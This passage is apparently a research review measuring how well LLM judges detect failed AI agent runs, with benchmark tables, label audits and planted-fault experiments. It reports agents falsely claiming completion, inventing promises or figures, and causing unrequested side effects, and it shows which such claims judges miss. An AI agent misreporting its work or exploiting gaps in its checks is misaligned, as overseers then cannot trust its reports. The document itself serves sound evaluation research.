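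The hard subset consists mostly of runs on which the annotators had disagreed. Many of its failures look like completed tasks, and many of its successes took a convoluted route. Every judge's accuracy fell by at least 20 points, to an average of 52%, and even the best judge did no better than one that marks every run as a failure. Accuracy fell most for lenient judges, and Qwen3-VL-30B marked nearly every failed run as a success.

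GPT-5.2 ranked fifteenth in accuracy on the full set but tied for fourth on the hard subset, even though it marked 70% of the successful runs there as failures. It ranked well on the subset only because most of the hard runs are failures. Its balanced accuracy there was 54%, barely above chance.

The error rates on this subset are much higher than a developer would see on ordinary runs, because the researchers chose difficult runs. The rates are more useful as a warning about agents whose failures look like successes. If agents get better at producing plausible records without completing more tasks, a judge's false-success rate on ordinary runs will rise towards the rates in the hard columns.

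Training can remove much of the leniency. Sun and colleagues turned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, into a judge called OS-Shepherd-9B. They first trained it on about 97,000 judgments on which several strong judges agreed, then trained it further on cases that were difficult for it, most of them false successes. Its false-success rate on the full set fell from 40% to 14%, while its false-failure rate rose from 1% to 13%. Balanced accuracy rose from 79% to 86%, so the training did more than make the judge stricter. According to the paper, the first stage produced most of the accuracy gain, and the second mostly shifted errors from false successes to false failures. Judging the full set costs about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B at list prices, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5.

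### A judge designed to avoid false successes

Rosset and colleagues reduced false successes by redesigning the judging procedure. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, splits the work into many small steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. The criteria may cover only what the user asked for. Early rubrics broke this rule, which caused false failures. For a task about finding a concert and songs by the performers, one rubric also demanded ticket prices and links, and failed a run that had done the job. Some criteria are conditional, such as the price of a window seat, which counts only if a suitable flight exists.
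2. The model scores the rubric using only the text of the agent's actions.
3. It rates each screenshot for relevance to each criterion, keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion, and writes down what they show.
4. It compares the rubric's assumptions with this evidence and drops any conditional criteria that don't apply.
5. It scores the rubric again, this time with the screenshot evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. If the two scores differ, the agent may have made something up. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.
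6. A separate pass looks for side effects that no rubric could have anticipated. One agent was only supposed to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but it also put the sensor in the shopping cart.
7. A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Small slips, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, don't count.

A typical run with 47 screenshots takes about 65 model calls. The separate pass for side effects seems worthwhile, because judges that check for everything at once are bad at detecting them. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the general-purpose models had F1 scores of only 27–34% on side effects.

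CUAVerifierBench, the test set for the verifier, contains only runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Microsoft's annotators labelled the 140 runs in one part, and annotators from the browser company Browserbase labelled the 106 in the other. The table compares the verifier with the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge, each with its original model. The last column in each half shows the success rate the judge would have reported, calculated from its error rates.

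| Judge | In-house: false successes | In-house: false failures | In-house: reported success rate (true rate about 58%) | Browserbase: false successes | Browserbase: false failures | Browserbase: reported success rate (true rate about 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 63% | 60% | 12% | 65% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 48% | 40% | 12% | 48% |
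| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 40% | 8% | 31% | 18% |

The Universal Verifier has a near-zero false-success rate but produces many false failures, a trade-off that suits filtering training data. For measuring an agent's success rate, the results are mixed. On the in-house runs, the verifier would have understated the rate by about 18 points. The WebVoyager evaluator, though far less accurate, would have been off by only five points because its false successes and false failures partly cancel out. On the Browserbase runs, where successes are rare, the verifier's estimate is nearly right, while the WebVoyager evaluator's is almost four times too high.

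The design explains some of the strictness, because a fabricated detail or a side effect can turn a pass into a failure, and few of the steps can do the reverse. During development, the verifier also failed runs over trivia, such as an agent's lack of evidence for saying that most Coursera courses are free to audit.

The verifier has an advantage over the other two judges because it runs on GPT-5.2, a newer model than their GPT-4o and o4-mini. When Rosset and colleagues ran the other two on GPT-5.2 as well, those judges' false-success rates fell substantially, but most of their false-failure rates rose and they still agreed with people less often than the verifier did.

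The 1% rate is probably too optimistic for new runs, because the first author developed the verifier over 32 experiments by checking its agreement with human labels, and the later tuning experiments also used the in-house runs. The rate is also based on only about 59 failed runs, so a true rate of 5% would not be surprising.

The Browserbase runs are a fairer test in this respect, but the annotators could change their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The error rates in the table use the final labels. Against the original labels, the verifier failed 62% of the successful runs and passed 5% of the failed ones. Its kappa was 0.39, lower than the 0.57 between two annotators. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other depends on the final labels.

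The annotators changed 34 judgments about success, 31 of them from success to failure to match the verifier. Some of these were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, but changed the judgment after seeing in the verifier's output that the same search results included a cheaper one. But the changes also make the other two judges look worse, because any run they passed that the annotators changed from success to failure now counts as a false success.

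### The same judge on different runs

A judge's error rates in a test against expert labels can be very different from its error rates on other runs. On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge with o4-mini passed 4% of the unsuccessful runs and failed 52% of the successful ones. On the Browserbase runs, it passed 40% of the unsuccessful runs and failed 12% of the successful ones.

WebJudge was very strict in one test and very lenient in the other. On AgentRewardBench, its verdicts would have given a success rate of 16% when the true rate was 27%. On the Browserbase runs, they would have given 48% when the true rate was 17%. Its crossing point moved from about 7% to 77%. A developer who relied on the first test would expect WebJudge to understate the score of almost any agent, but it greatly overstated Fara-7B's.

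GPT-4o's false-success rate varies just as much when the prompt and input change along with the runs. GPT-4o was the best judge on AgentRewardBench, with a rate of 13%, but its rate on *OSReward* was 31%. As the WebVoyager evaluator, it passed 45% of the failed in-house runs and 60% of the failed Browserbase runs.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the failed runs ended. Rosset and colleagues found that 707 of the 1,302 AgentRewardBench runs stopped because the agent ran out of steps. Only 6% of those runs succeeded, compared with 52% of the runs that the agents ended themselves. About 70% of the failures in the set are therefore runs that reached the step limit, which are usually easy to judge. If the GPT-4o judge rejected all of them, its false-success rate on the remaining failures would be about 44%, compared with 13% on all failures. Fara-7B ran out of steps only 5% of the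 time on a larger sample of tasks from the benchmark that Browserbase's annotators used, so nearly all of its failures end with an answer or a claim that a judge might accept.

That can't fully explain WebJudge's results. Even if all its false successes on AgentRewardBench came from runs that the agents ended themselves, its false-success rate on the failures among those runs would be only about 13%. The tasks and the rules for what counts as success also differ. Rosset and colleagues disputed some of the AgentRewardBench labels, and their verifier influenced the Browserbase labels, which probably raised WebJudge's false-success rate there.

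Longer runs are also harder to judge. Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on tasks from OSWorld and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmark's checking programs. In runs of more than 16 steps, the false-success rate rose from 20% to 37% and accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. The checking programs also make mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often don't show whether an agent completed the earlier parts of a long task.

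Error rates also depend on how difficult the runs are. Wan and colleagues built a test set of 278 tasks on which an early version of their own judge was unsure. OS-Shepherd-9B marked 37% of the successful runs in this set as failures, compared with 13% in the full *OSReward* set and 34% in the hard *OSReward* subset, so difficulty may account for most of the increase over the full set. A human expert who judged the same 278 runs failed 16% of the successful ones, and 20% of the runs the expert passed were failures. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, was stricter than the expert. Only 13% of the runs it passed were failures, but it failed 30% of the successful ones.

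A developer who wants the error rates for a new agent therefore needs many labelled runs from that agent. The Browserbase set contains only about 18 successful runs, so the verifier's false-failure rate, measured at 31%, could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. Measuring a rate of around 30% to within ten points takes about 80 successful runs, which means labelling about 400 runs if the agent succeeds 20% of the time.

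## Audits of the reference labels themselves

The error rates in the last section were calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If an agent completes its task but a checking program wrongly rejects the run, and the judge correctly passes it, the test records the judge's verdict as a false success.

Let m be the share of runs labelled as failures that really succeeded. The judge passes these runs as often as it passes any success, and it passes the real failures at its usual false-success rate:

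measured false-success rate = FPR × (1 − m) + TPR × m

If m is 10%, the example judge's false-success rate appears to be 17% instead of 10%, and almost half of its apparent false successes are correct passes. Even a perfect judge would seem to pass 10% of the failures. The formula assumes the judge treats a wrongly labelled run like any other run with the same real outcome.

Annotators can also label failed runs as successes. If 10% of the runs labelled as successes really failed, the example judge's recall would appear to be 73% instead of 80%, because the judge correctly rejects most of those failed runs. These labelling errors also hide false successes, because when the annotator and the judge both pass a failed run, the test counts the judge as correct. The judge is probably more likely to pass a failed run if the annotator also passed it, in which case the measured false-success rate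 is too low.

The value of m, the share of recorded failures that are really successes, depends on the agent as well as the labels. Recorded failures are less reliable for better agents. If a checking program rejects 10% of real successes and never passes a failure, m is about 2% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, 9% at a success rate of 50% and 29% at 80%.

### Checking programs that reject correct runs

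In OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, a script for each task decides whether the agent succeeded. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, audited these scripts using runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They checked every run the scripts passed and found no failures. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected runs and marked 37 and 35 of them as real successes, agreeing on 34. The agent passed the scripts on 55.9% of 361 tasks, which leaves about 159 rejected runs. The 34 agreed successes are about 21% of these, which is the value of m.

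Many of the scripts accept only one solution. One task was to change Chrome's language to Korean, and the script failed an agent that did so with shell commands. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed, and the script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" but not "Mount Huashan.jpg".

Cui and colleagues scored eight judges, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, against both the scripts and the corrected labels. One was their own judge, VAGEN, which can look up old screenshots, run commands and operate the computer to check the result. The table shows four of the eight, with false-success rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

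| Judge | What it uses | Recall, corrected labels | False successes, script labels | False successes, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidGen | All actions and the final screenshot | 77% | 26% | 12% |
| FullTrajEval | All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 90% | 37% | 24% |
| ProRe | A second agent that probes the computer | 91% | 34% | 19% |
| VAGEN | Screenshots on request, commands and the computer itself | 95% | 31% | 12% |

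Across all eight judges, the average false-success rate fell from 32% to 18%. With the corrected error rates and an m of 21%, the formula predicts the 32% measured against the scripts, which means the judges passed the wrongly rejected runs about as often as other successes.

The wrong labels also distorted the comparison between judges. Measured against the scripts' labels, VAGEN looked more lenient than AndroidGen, although the two pass about the same share of real failures. VAGEN recognises more successes, including those that the scripts wrongly rejected, and each of these counted as a false success.

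For a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the average fell from 17% to 9%. This result is less reliable because the published figures for one judge imply 102 real successes and those for another imply 111, and a single set of labels can't give both numbers.

Web benchmarks have the same problem. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on 165 tasks from WebArena and reviewed every run the benchmark's evaluator rejected. Of the 468 rejected runs, 47 had succeeded, which gives an m of 10%. The usual causes were strict rules about answer format, changes to a website that the evaluator missed, and agents that got a valid result but then stopped in a way the evaluator didn't accept. The reviewers changed a label only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the request, and they didn't rely on the agent's own notes.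 They didn't review the runs the evaluator had passed, so the audit doesn't measure wrong passes.

Wrong passes occur in WebArena. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the project page for a repaired version of the benchmark, describes a task that required an agent to retrieve data. The agent only opened the right page, but it passed because the original evaluator checked nothing else. The accompanying paper, *WebArena Verified*, reports an audit of all 812 tasks. The new evaluators compare values instead of matching text, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For tasks that change something, they check the website's stored data. The repairs reduced wrong failures by about 11% for the one agent tested.

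For coding agents, most of the evidence concerns flawed problems, not mislabelled runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The 59.4% is not an estimate of m, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed and because one flawed problem can cause many mislabelled runs or none.

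A later audit covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the tests could also pass an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little.

### Annotators who pass failed runs

The evidence suggests that human labels err mostly in the other direction, by counting failed runs as successes. Rosset and colleagues disputed 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench runs (27%) that the original annotators had passed. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small enough to be compatible with a dispute rate anywhere from about 14% to 44%, and it included only runs that the agents had ended themselves. Only one person did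 the review, and some of the disputes may come from stricter rules about what counts as success.

The original annotators disagreed with each other 10.7% of the time, which gives another rough estimate of how often they were wrong. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each was wrong about 6% of the time. Mistakes that both made would not show up in the disagreement rate.

The labels on the Browserbase runs changed much more. After the annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their outcome labels. The published error rates imply that these changes lowered the agent's measured success rate from about 28% to 16%.

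One annotator had credited an agent's list of services at UPS locations because they sounded like normal UPS services, then rechecked the screenshots and found that none of them showed those services. Of the 34 label changes, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict. But the study can't show whether annotators were correcting mistakes or were simply persuaded, because no group reviewed the runs a second time without the verifier's reasons, and nobody tested whether persuasive reasons for a wrong verdict would also change labels. The annotators' agreement with each other rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%, so the verifier's reasons did little to settle their disagreements.

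### A language model as adjudicator

Li used GPT-5.5 to look for wrong labels in a study of three judges on SWE-bench. Li gave the model the problem, the maintainers' fix, the relevant tests and the agent's patch, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. It reviewed 489 patches from 35 agents.

| Test result | Judges' verdicts | Patches reviewed | Label disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | At least two of three accepted | 175 | 23.4% |
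| Failed | All three rejected | 69 | 2.9% |
| Passed | At least two of three rejected | 175 | 49.1% |
| Passed | All three accepted | 70 | 2.9% |

Disputes should be more common where judges and tests disagree, even if few labels are wrong overall. In the earlier example where m is 10%, wrong labels make up 47% of the apparent false successes but only about 2% of the runs the judge rejected.

A simple average of the four rates would be misleading because the sample has a different mix of patches from the full study. Li took up to five patches per agent from each group where most judges disagreed with the tests, but up to two from each group where all three agreed with them. Pooling the failed patches in the sample would put m at 18%. Weighting the two rates for failed patches by the share the judges accepted and rejected in the full study would give 13% if they accepted half, and 7% if they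 accepted a fifth. Even a weighted average requires a guess about the patches on which only one judge disagreed with the tests, because Li did not sample them.

The adjudicator, GPT-5.5, may also share the judges' mistakes, since it too is a language model and two of the judges also come from OpenAI. If a patch looks right but breaks in an unusual case that the tests cover, the judges may accept it, and the adjudicator may do the same and dispute a correct label. The adjudicator had the maintainers' fix, which the judges lacked, but this could bias it against valid patches that work differently. Its most believable disputes concern 18 of the 41 failures that judges accepted. In those cases, it found that the tests might demand more than the problem description, the same flaw that OpenAI's engineers found.

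Li used the disputes to adjust the judges' error rates, making assumptions where the sample had gaps. The average false-success rate fell from 59% to 57% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 61% to 57% for GPT-5 mini and from 37% to 34% for GPT-6 Sol. If the adjudicator is roughly right, wrong labels explain only a small part of these judges' measured false-success rates. Independent engineers have not yet reviewed the patches.

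### Which published rates are too high or too low

False-success rates measured against checking programs are probably too high, but by amounts that vary widely. The excess was about 14 points for the Claude agent on OSWorld-Verified and two to four points in Li's adjustment for SWE-bench. In the OSWorld test by Sun and colleagues, the measured rate rose from 20% to 37% in longer runs. If 10% of the runs that the programs failed were actually successful, and the judges passed 80% of real successes, the true rates would be about 13% and 32%. The rate would still rise with length unless the programs also rejected more correct runs among the long ones.

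The rates Lù and colleagues measured against expert labels are more likely to be too low than too high. If Rosset and colleagues are right that 27% of the labelled successes among runs the agents ended themselves were failures, roughly 70 of the 295 labelled successes in the test set were failures. If the GPT-4o judge passed those runs as often as it passed other labelled successes, its false-success rate would be about 19% instead of 13%.

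For the Browserbase runs, WebJudge's false-success rate depends on which labels are right. It would be about 32% instead of 40% if the original labels were correct and WebJudge passed the relabelled runs as often as it passed other successes. The Universal Verifier's false-success rate hardly depends on which labels are used.

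## Experiments with planted faults and altered inputs

Comparing a judge's verdicts with reference labels measures how often it is wrong but doesn't show why. A judge that passes an unfinished run may lack the evidence, fail to check the evidence it has, or accept the agent's claim to have finished. To separate these causes, researchers change one thing at a time, either in the run or in what the judge sees of it, and compare the verdicts.

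### Planting one fault in a correct run

Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk for an online shop. A fixed script handles every request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a human, and replies. A program then makes a single edit to the run and replays it, so the tools return what they would after that change. The resulting dataset has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The labels are exact because they follow from how the program built each run.

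Two of the judges used the same open model, Qwen2.5 14B. The first read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The second read every step, with instructions to check each one against the shop's procedure. Four of the six faults leave the reply unchanged, so the first judge couldn't detect them.

Mohammadi measures detection by paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags.

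| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
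| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flags 34–76% of the cases with planted faults it can't see, and it flags the clean originals just as often. It objected to 13 of 17 clean replies about full-price refunds and to none of the 50 about expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Its flag rate is high for skipped eligibility checks only because the program planted that fault in cases where a refund was due, which the judge often flags even without a fault. On a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20–26% of the faulty cases with the same prompt, and its paired discrimination was again zero.

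Paired discrimination is Youden's J with a matched comparison group. The matching matters because subtracting the reply-only judge's flag rate on all clean runs, 33%, would give it a J of about 0.41 on skipped eligibility checks, a fault it had no way to see. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but had a paired discrimination of about zero. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that read and write patient records.

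These are not false-success rates for task completion, because in 175 of the 300 faulty runs the case still ended with the right refund or the right handover to a human. Someone who grades only outcomes could reasonably pass those runs.

### Seeing the evidence and checking it

The two judges differed in both what they saw and their instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. A judge shown only the reply but told to check every step still had a paired discrimination of about zero on the faults that leave the reply unchanged. A judge shown every step but told to assess only the reply scored 0.69. It caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Judges had to see the steps to detect any of these faults, and they caught the less conspicuous ones reliably only when they were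 also told to check every step.

Even the step-checking judge passed nearly all the runs with invented promises. It had the whole record, and its instructions allowed a reply to assert only what the record supports. In one run the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record contains no subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

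The judge caught only nine of the 50 invented promises. Eight of those nine were the same sentence, about a voucher, which it flagged every time. It flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. The explanations for 39 of its 41 misses discuss the reply, and at least 11 mention the invented promise and accept it. The judge had all the evidence it needed in these runs but did not check the promise against it.

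### Removing screenshots and text

In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues varied the input to 12 judges that normally saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Replacing the five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. In a separate test with one to 16 final screenshots, each judge's accuracy varied by two or three points with no trend. The judges always had at least one screenshot, so these tests show only that extra screenshots added little.

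Removing all text of the agent's thoughts and actions reduced accuracy by 7.2 points and flipped 22.7% of verdicts. The loss was several times larger on web tasks, where the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier. Removing only the thoughts reduced accuracy by 1.8 points and flipped 11.6% of verdicts.

Every flip either corrects a verdict or spoils one, so we can calculate the share of each from these figures. Without the text, about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. When only the thoughts were removed, the shares were about 7% and 5%.

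Some flips occur by chance. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judges on the same input with random sampling, 6–9% of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots flipped 5–7%, which the team treats as no more than noise. The comparison slightly favors that conclusion, because the screenshot tests used the most likely output at each step, which should vary less between runs. These flips mostly cancel out in a benchmark score, but they matter more in training, where the model learns from each verdict separately.

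Sun and colleagues conclude that judges pass failed runs that end with a confident claim because they rely on the agent's own narrative. Some other results fit this explanation. On the hard subset, judges had more trouble with failures that show only on the screen, such as a misread number, than with planning mistakes, which leave evidence in the text. In one false success, the task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made the run look complete.

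The removal test supports a weaker conclusion. Most of the accuracy loss came from removing the action log, which is useful evidence. Removing the agent's thoughts also made the judges slightly less accurate, so on balance the agent's narrative helped them. The narrative could still cause false successes while preventing more false failures, but overall accuracy can't show that. The judges' prompt had also warned them that the action history might wrongly claim success.

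### Untrue completion claims

Advani studied the runs most likely to deceive a judge, those in which the agent falsely says it finished the task. The main source was 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failures (36%), the agent ended by falsely claiming it had finished, according to phrase-matching rules that agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample.

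Five judges then graded about 95 runs with untrue claims and 105 successful ones. The table shows each judge's AUROC, which measures how well it separated the two groups. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Judge | Full run | Closing message removed | Full run plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
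| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Three other set-ups gave the judge a checklist, told it to go through the run turn by turn, or removed everything the agent wrote to the customer. They scored between 0.458 and 0.605, and no set-up exceeded 0.65. The task specification, which included a list of expected actions that the agent never had, raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632, still far from reliable.

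These scores are low partly because the test leaves out the easy failures, in which the agent admits it could not do the task. On web runs with all kinds of failure, *To Jev or Not to Jev* measured an AUROC of 0.93 for a newer model. But the judges also missed some signal in the tau2-bench records. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. It had the advantage that it could partly learn the selection rule, because Advani had selected the failed runs by their wording and the successful ones by outcome alone.

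Advani argues that confident closing language misleads the judges. The main evidence is that, among failed runs, judges rated those with admitted failures as more likely to have failed than those with untrue claims in 70–82% of comparisons. But an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed, so a sensible judge would also rate the runs this way. Removing the closing message, a more direct test, changed the AUROC by −0.02 to +0.08, with an average gain of 0.03. With only about 100 runs in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the effect may be small or absent.

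A test in the study's appendix gives stronger support. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 failed runs, replacing an admission of failure with a confident report of success and leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%) with explicit admissions. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is about 14%.

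The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents that operate simulated personal apps by writing code. The agents write no closing message, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps and, in some set-ups, the task. The best AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges treating long, complicated sequences as a sign of completion. The result is weak evidence about false successes, because all 200 runs in the test had failed. The AUROC measured whether judges could separate runs in which the agent reported success from runs in which it reported failure. A perfect judge would fail all 200 runs and could still score about 0.5. Advani's explanation is also untested, because the experiments varied the prompt but not the length of the sequence.

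### A randomized test of the agent's final message

Li tested whether an agent's final message makes judges accept bad work, using patches from 21 coding agents on 100 SWE-bench issues. Each judge graded every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The third version was a placebo, to show whether any extra text from the agent would affect the grades.

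On the roughly 820 patches that had failed their tests, adding the agent's own message changed the false-success rate as follows.

| Judge | Change in false-success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The placebo had no detectable effect either, and recall fell by less than half a point for each judge. Verdicts on individual patches were much less stable. When the judges later graded the same patch-only prompts again, 8–12% of verdicts changed, close to the 6–9% in *OSReward*.

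### Why the results differ

Low statistical power can't explain why Li found no effect. The intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 3.5 points, and Advani's rewriting test changed 24% of verdicts. Opposite effects for different agents could cancel out in the average. Gemini's results varied between agents more than chance would predict, from −20 to +11 points, but this was one of several exploratory tests and each agent contributed few patches.

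The experiments changed different things, and that explains more.

| Study | Change to the judge's input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Removed thoughts and actions | Accuracy fell 7.2 points |
| Sun and colleagues | Removed thoughts only | Accuracy fell 1.8 points |
| Advani | Removed the closing message | AUROC changed by −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Advani | Replaced an admission of failure with a claim of success | 24% of verdicts changed |
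| Li | Added the agent's final message | False-success rate changed by −1.5 to +0.6 points |

In the two tests that only added or removed the final message, it generally had little effect on the verdict. The large effect came from the rewriting test, which both added a false claim and removed a true admission. Removing the admission might be enough to change a verdict, whatever replaced it. A submitted patch already implies that the agent considers the issue fixed, so a message that repeats this gives the judge little new information. In customer service, however, the closing message can be the clearest sign that the agent gave up.

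The judges also had different evidence. In the coding test they always had the complete patch, so they could assess the code itself. In *OSReward*, the text was often the only record of the earlier steps, so removing it took away evidence as well as claims. Advani's judge models were also mostly older than Li's, and newer models may be harder to mislead. To settle the question, researchers would have to show the same judges each failed run with a claim of success, with an admission of failure and with no message, in both domains.

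Findings so far suggest that judges err more because evidence is missing or unchecked than because an agent's closing message persuades them. One remedy is to let the judge collect evidence itself. In one run from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the agent's workspace read the script the agent had written, inspected the finished files and correctly passed the work. But access to evidence doesn't guarantee an impartial check, and the paper examines confirmation bias in such judges.

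### How far planted faults resemble natural failures

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests itself. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, all early stops. The step-checking judge passed 7 of these 13 natural early stops (54%), compared with 6 of 50 planted ones (12%) in the same series of tests.

The planted version was easier to catch because the agent wrote "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which made it clear that the work was unfinished. In the seven natural failures that the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved. In *OSReward*, too, most of the judges' mistakes came from passing agents that had stopped short of the goal.

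The advantage of seeing every step also disappeared on the natural runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failures and 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, for a J of 0.46. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the failures and 4 of the passed runs, for a J of 0.38. On the planted faults, paired discrimination was 0.15 for the reply-only judge and 0.84 for the step-checking judge. Thirteen failures are too few to say which judge is better on natural runs. The checker also can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises, and all four passed runs that the step-checking judge flagged contained a repeated call, so some of those flags may have been correct.

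Planted faults can also leave clues that real faults would not. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the full price but its reply stated the smaller, authorised amount. In all 20 cases where the real agent issued a refund, its reply stated the amount it had paid. Each run with a planted fault also contains only one error, whereas real agents often make one mistake after another.

The mix of natural failures also varies between agents and tasks. In the tau2-bench runs, untrue completion claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. They accounted for nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks. A test with equal numbers of each planted fault can show which faults a judge detects, but to predict the judge's false-success rate, a developer also needs to know how often the agent makes each one.

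## Experiments with thresholds, prompts and stronger judge models

A developer who can't give a judge better evidence can still change its threshold, prompt or model. These changes are easy to make, but many of them reduce false successes only by increasing false failures, or the reverse.

### Moving along a curve or to a better one

If a judge returns a score, its error rates depend on the threshold for passing a run. The highest threshold marks every run as failed, and the lowest marks every run as passed. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false-success rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis as the threshold varies. Random guessing gives the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a perfect judge reaches the top left corner. The AUROC is the area under the curve. Collot and colleagues point out that Youden's J is a point's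 height above the diagonal. A judge that returns only "pass" or "fail" has a single point instead of a curve.

Changing the threshold moves a judge along its ROC curve, which can reduce false successes or false failures but not both. To reduce both, a developer needs a judge with a higher curve.

Wan and colleagues drew the curve for SeekJudge-9B. On AgentRewardBench, the area under the curve was 0.935, and every other judge they compared lay below the curve. CUAJudge, for example, passed 54% of the successful runs, while SeekJudge-9B passes 70% at a threshold that gives the same false-success rate. Strictness therefore explains only some of CUAJudge's false failures. On another benchmark, CUAStepBench, the area was 0.808, and a judge that worked as an agent in OpenAI's Codex lay above the curve, so the ranking of two judges can depend on which runs they grade.

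### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a judge's probabilities are calibrated, which means that 80% of the runs it rates at 0.8 really succeeded. Let p be the probability that a run succeeded, C_FP the cost of a false success and C_FN the cost of a false failure. Passing the run has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and failing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Passing is cheaper when

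p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false success is four times as bad as a false failure, the threshold is 0.8. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

The threshold that maximises J (recall minus the false-success rate) usually differs from the one the cost formula gives. Passing a run with success probability p adds to recall in proportion to p / base rate, and to the false-success rate in proportion to (1 − p) / (1 − base rate). The first is larger whenever p is above the base rate, so the best threshold for J is the base rate. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, that means passing any run with p above 0.2. The cost formula gives 0.2 only if a false failure is considered four times as bad as a false success.

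Suppose a calibrated judge grades 1,000 runs, 200 of which succeeded. It rates 100 runs at 0.9, 100 at 0.6, 100 at 0.3 and the other 700 at about 0.03.

| Threshold | Correct passes | False successes | False failures | J | Total errors | Cost if a false success counts four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 10 | 110 | 0.44 | 120 | 150 |
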